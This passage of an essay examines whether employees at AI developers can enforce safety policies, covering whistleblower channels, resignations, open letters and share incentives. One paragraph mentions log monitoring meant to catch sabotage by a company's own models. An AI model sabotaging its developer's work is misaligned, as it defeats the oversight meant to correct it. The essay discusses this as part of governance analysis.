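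Few colleagues opposed the ethics staff openly. Product teams were friendly until advice threatened a launch date. Companies rewarded people for raising metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and it was hard to measure a harm that hadn't happened. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Academics had repeatedly criticized one large company for racial bias in its algorithms, yet a director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

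Some interviewees narrowed the gap anyway. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Others found an influential ally on the team or got involved while the product was still an idea. Their success varied with the people they were dealing with. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he saw no protection for doing so. He left before there was anything to expose, so the company lost someone who would probably have objected.

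Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies. At some of them, ethics staff had turned optional reviews into compulsory steps before release and built fairness measurements into engineers' everyday tools. But they had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, managers told one scientist three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

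Staff usually succeeded when they could present an ethical problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a public relations crisis, and rarely otherwise. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement.

If this carries over to safety frameworks, employees will get companies to carry out promised tests sooner than promised delays, because testing seldom conflicts with a launch, while a delay always does. Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* fits this. He credited the old policy with better filters but didn't think it would have made Anthropic pause.

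Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product management, the group that ethics staff in these studies had seen as holding real power. Only 14 per cent of those surveyed had tried to make an AI system misbehave as a test. The odds of doing so were about 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI, and leaders' commitment was associated with higher odds of every practice in the survey. The answers are self-reported, and careful companies may be more likely to have policies. Still, the managers saw themselves as upholding standards their leaders had set. One trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the tools as responsible.

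These studies suggest that employees are better at carrying out what leaders want than at overruling them. Many of the people studied worked on fairness or harmful content, and several lost their jobs in layoffs. Safety researchers at the leading AI developers probably have more bargaining power, but their employers still reward them for shipping models.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

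Anthropic gives its staff more support for reporting concerns than most of these ethics workers had. Under version 3.4 of its policy, employees can report suspected breaches anonymously or by name, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on complaints it couldn't substantiate. It must notify the board of a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but only "may" notify the public. In early 2026, Anthropic also added a way to ask informally about a possible breach, which should help employees who aren't sure whether something is one.

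AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who thinks the company endangered people while following that policy has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but a suggestion doesn't trigger an investigation.

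Employees also see more evidence than outsiders do. Anthropic used to promise unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees that month, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so 200 would be less than 4 per cent.

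The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses those 200 employees, and who they are probably matters more than how many there are. Two hundred loyal managers would be a weaker check than fifty people who included the company's known sceptics. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. Otherwise, it must get one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Anthropic relies on these employees to judge the redactions, noting that those with the full text can object if they think the public version is significantly redacted.

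Anthropic must now keep logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This should help it catch spies and sabotage by its own models, but it could also make disclosure harder, because an employee collecting evidence of a breach may look a lot like a spy.

Since January 2026, California's transparency law has protected AI whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, so having one is no longer much evidence that a developer is sincere.

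An engineer on a product team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law. Violating the framework a developer publishes under the transparency law may now count, because the state can fine the developer for it, but violating a separate voluntary policy may not. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance framework. Neither law gives much protection to an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. Since Anthropic listed its shares, federal law has also protected employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include a false safety claim in a securities filing.

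### What changed after people resigned

In July 2023, OpenAI promised one-fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share.

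Outsiders couldn't have measured this shortfall, so the case is good evidence that insiders can expose a gap between policy and practice. But OpenAI disbanded the team, so the case offers little evidence that insiders can close such a gap. Later that month, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, an early form of the body that can now halt a release. The criticism may have hastened this, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model and might have created the committee anyway.

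Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI a month before Leike. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although, according to the *New York Times*, he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. An insincere critic would have been unlikely to accept that loss. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI released former employees from these agreements and said it would not take back shares they had already earned. This is the clearest change to follow a safety resignation at an AI developer, but it affected former employees' freedom to criticize OpenAI, not how the company tests or releases models.

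Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. About two weeks later, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier promise to pause. The letter was too general for outsiders to tell whether the coming revision influenced his decision.

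The most powerful threat to resign came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might leave in the revolt that brought back Sam Altman. They were not trying to enforce a safety policy. Many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, though many may also have trusted Altman more than the board. Employees can evidently overrule a board, but they may use that power against the people who are supposed to restrain the chief executive.

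### Two letters from employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

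A count in thezvi's post, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggests that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI lab. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about the pace of AI, or its employees may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers included senior executives, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Signing it was therefore a weak test of whether employees would defy their employers.

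The letter could even make it easier for a company not to pause. Its signers accept that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. People who believe this have less reason to punish their own employer for failing to pause.

The companies' next steps are also hard to attribute to the letter. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier, and Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

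An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked more of the signers' own employers by urging Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached 1,000, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

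These signatures are better evidence of what employees would resist, because signing meant opposing business their employers apparently wanted. To learn whether the letter constrained either company, one would need draft contract terms from before and after it appeared.

### Shares, secrecy and agreement

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed what its employees stand to lose. If a disclosure cut the share price by a tenth, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million, and colleagues would have similar losses. Shares that employees can't yet sell, or would forfeit by leaving, give them a reason to stay and keep quiet. Once they can sell, the effect may reverse, because someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign. This check is therefore likely to be weakest in the first months after the listing.

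Secrecy agreements can limit what employees say even after they leave. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. But ordinary confidentiality obligations can still prevent a former employee from describing a company's tests, and an accusation of carelessness without those details will persuade few people.

Resigning also removes the employees most likely to object to later decisions. If ten people on a safety team of fifty would refuse to approve a rushed test, and all ten resign over the first one, there may be nobody left to object to the second. After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, where he may serve as the internal critic he had been at OpenAI.

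Employees may not act as a check on a policy change they honestly agree with, and outsiders would find this limit the hardest to detect. If the Anthropic employees who best understood the promise to pause came to believe that pausing alone would do harm, they had no reason to resign when the company dropped it. They may be right. But people who have worked at a company for years, like their colleagues and own shares in it may also find its arguments more convincing than they otherwise would, perhaps without noticing.

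### Testing the claim with departures

If employees punish a company for weakening its policy, more safety staff should leave after it drops a demanding promise than after it clarifies a definition. A researcher could estimate departure dates from public career histories and compare departures in the three months after each revision with those at other times. Comparing safety staff with the company's other staff would help separate the effect of the revision from that of a share sale or layoffs.

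Researchers could learn little from departures after one policy revision at one company. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and normally loses 15 a year, or about four in three months. At least eight would have to leave in the three months after a revision for the increase to be statistically significant. Even if the revision doubled the departure rate, the chance of seeing that many departures would be slightly under 50%. Researchers would need to combine data from several companies and revisions. They would also need to ask people why they left, since safety researchers are in demand and may leave for a better offer.

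A lack of departures would be ambiguous too. Employees might agree with the change, or they might be afraid to lose their shares. The company might also have dropped a worse version after employees complained, in which case the check would have worked without outsiders seeing it.

Internal records could distinguish these cases. Anthropic's board already receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive employees' feedback on each risk report. Without revealing trade secrets, the company could publish how many objections it received and how many led to a new test, a changed safeguard or a later launch. Because a low number could mean that little was wrong or that people were afraid to speak, an outside body should also survey the staff anonymously. It could ask whether they would expect retaliation for objecting, and whether they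 believe the company would delay a profitable model if its policy required it to. Comparing the answers of people who joined in different years would also show whether the process Tilcsik described is happening or happening in reverse.
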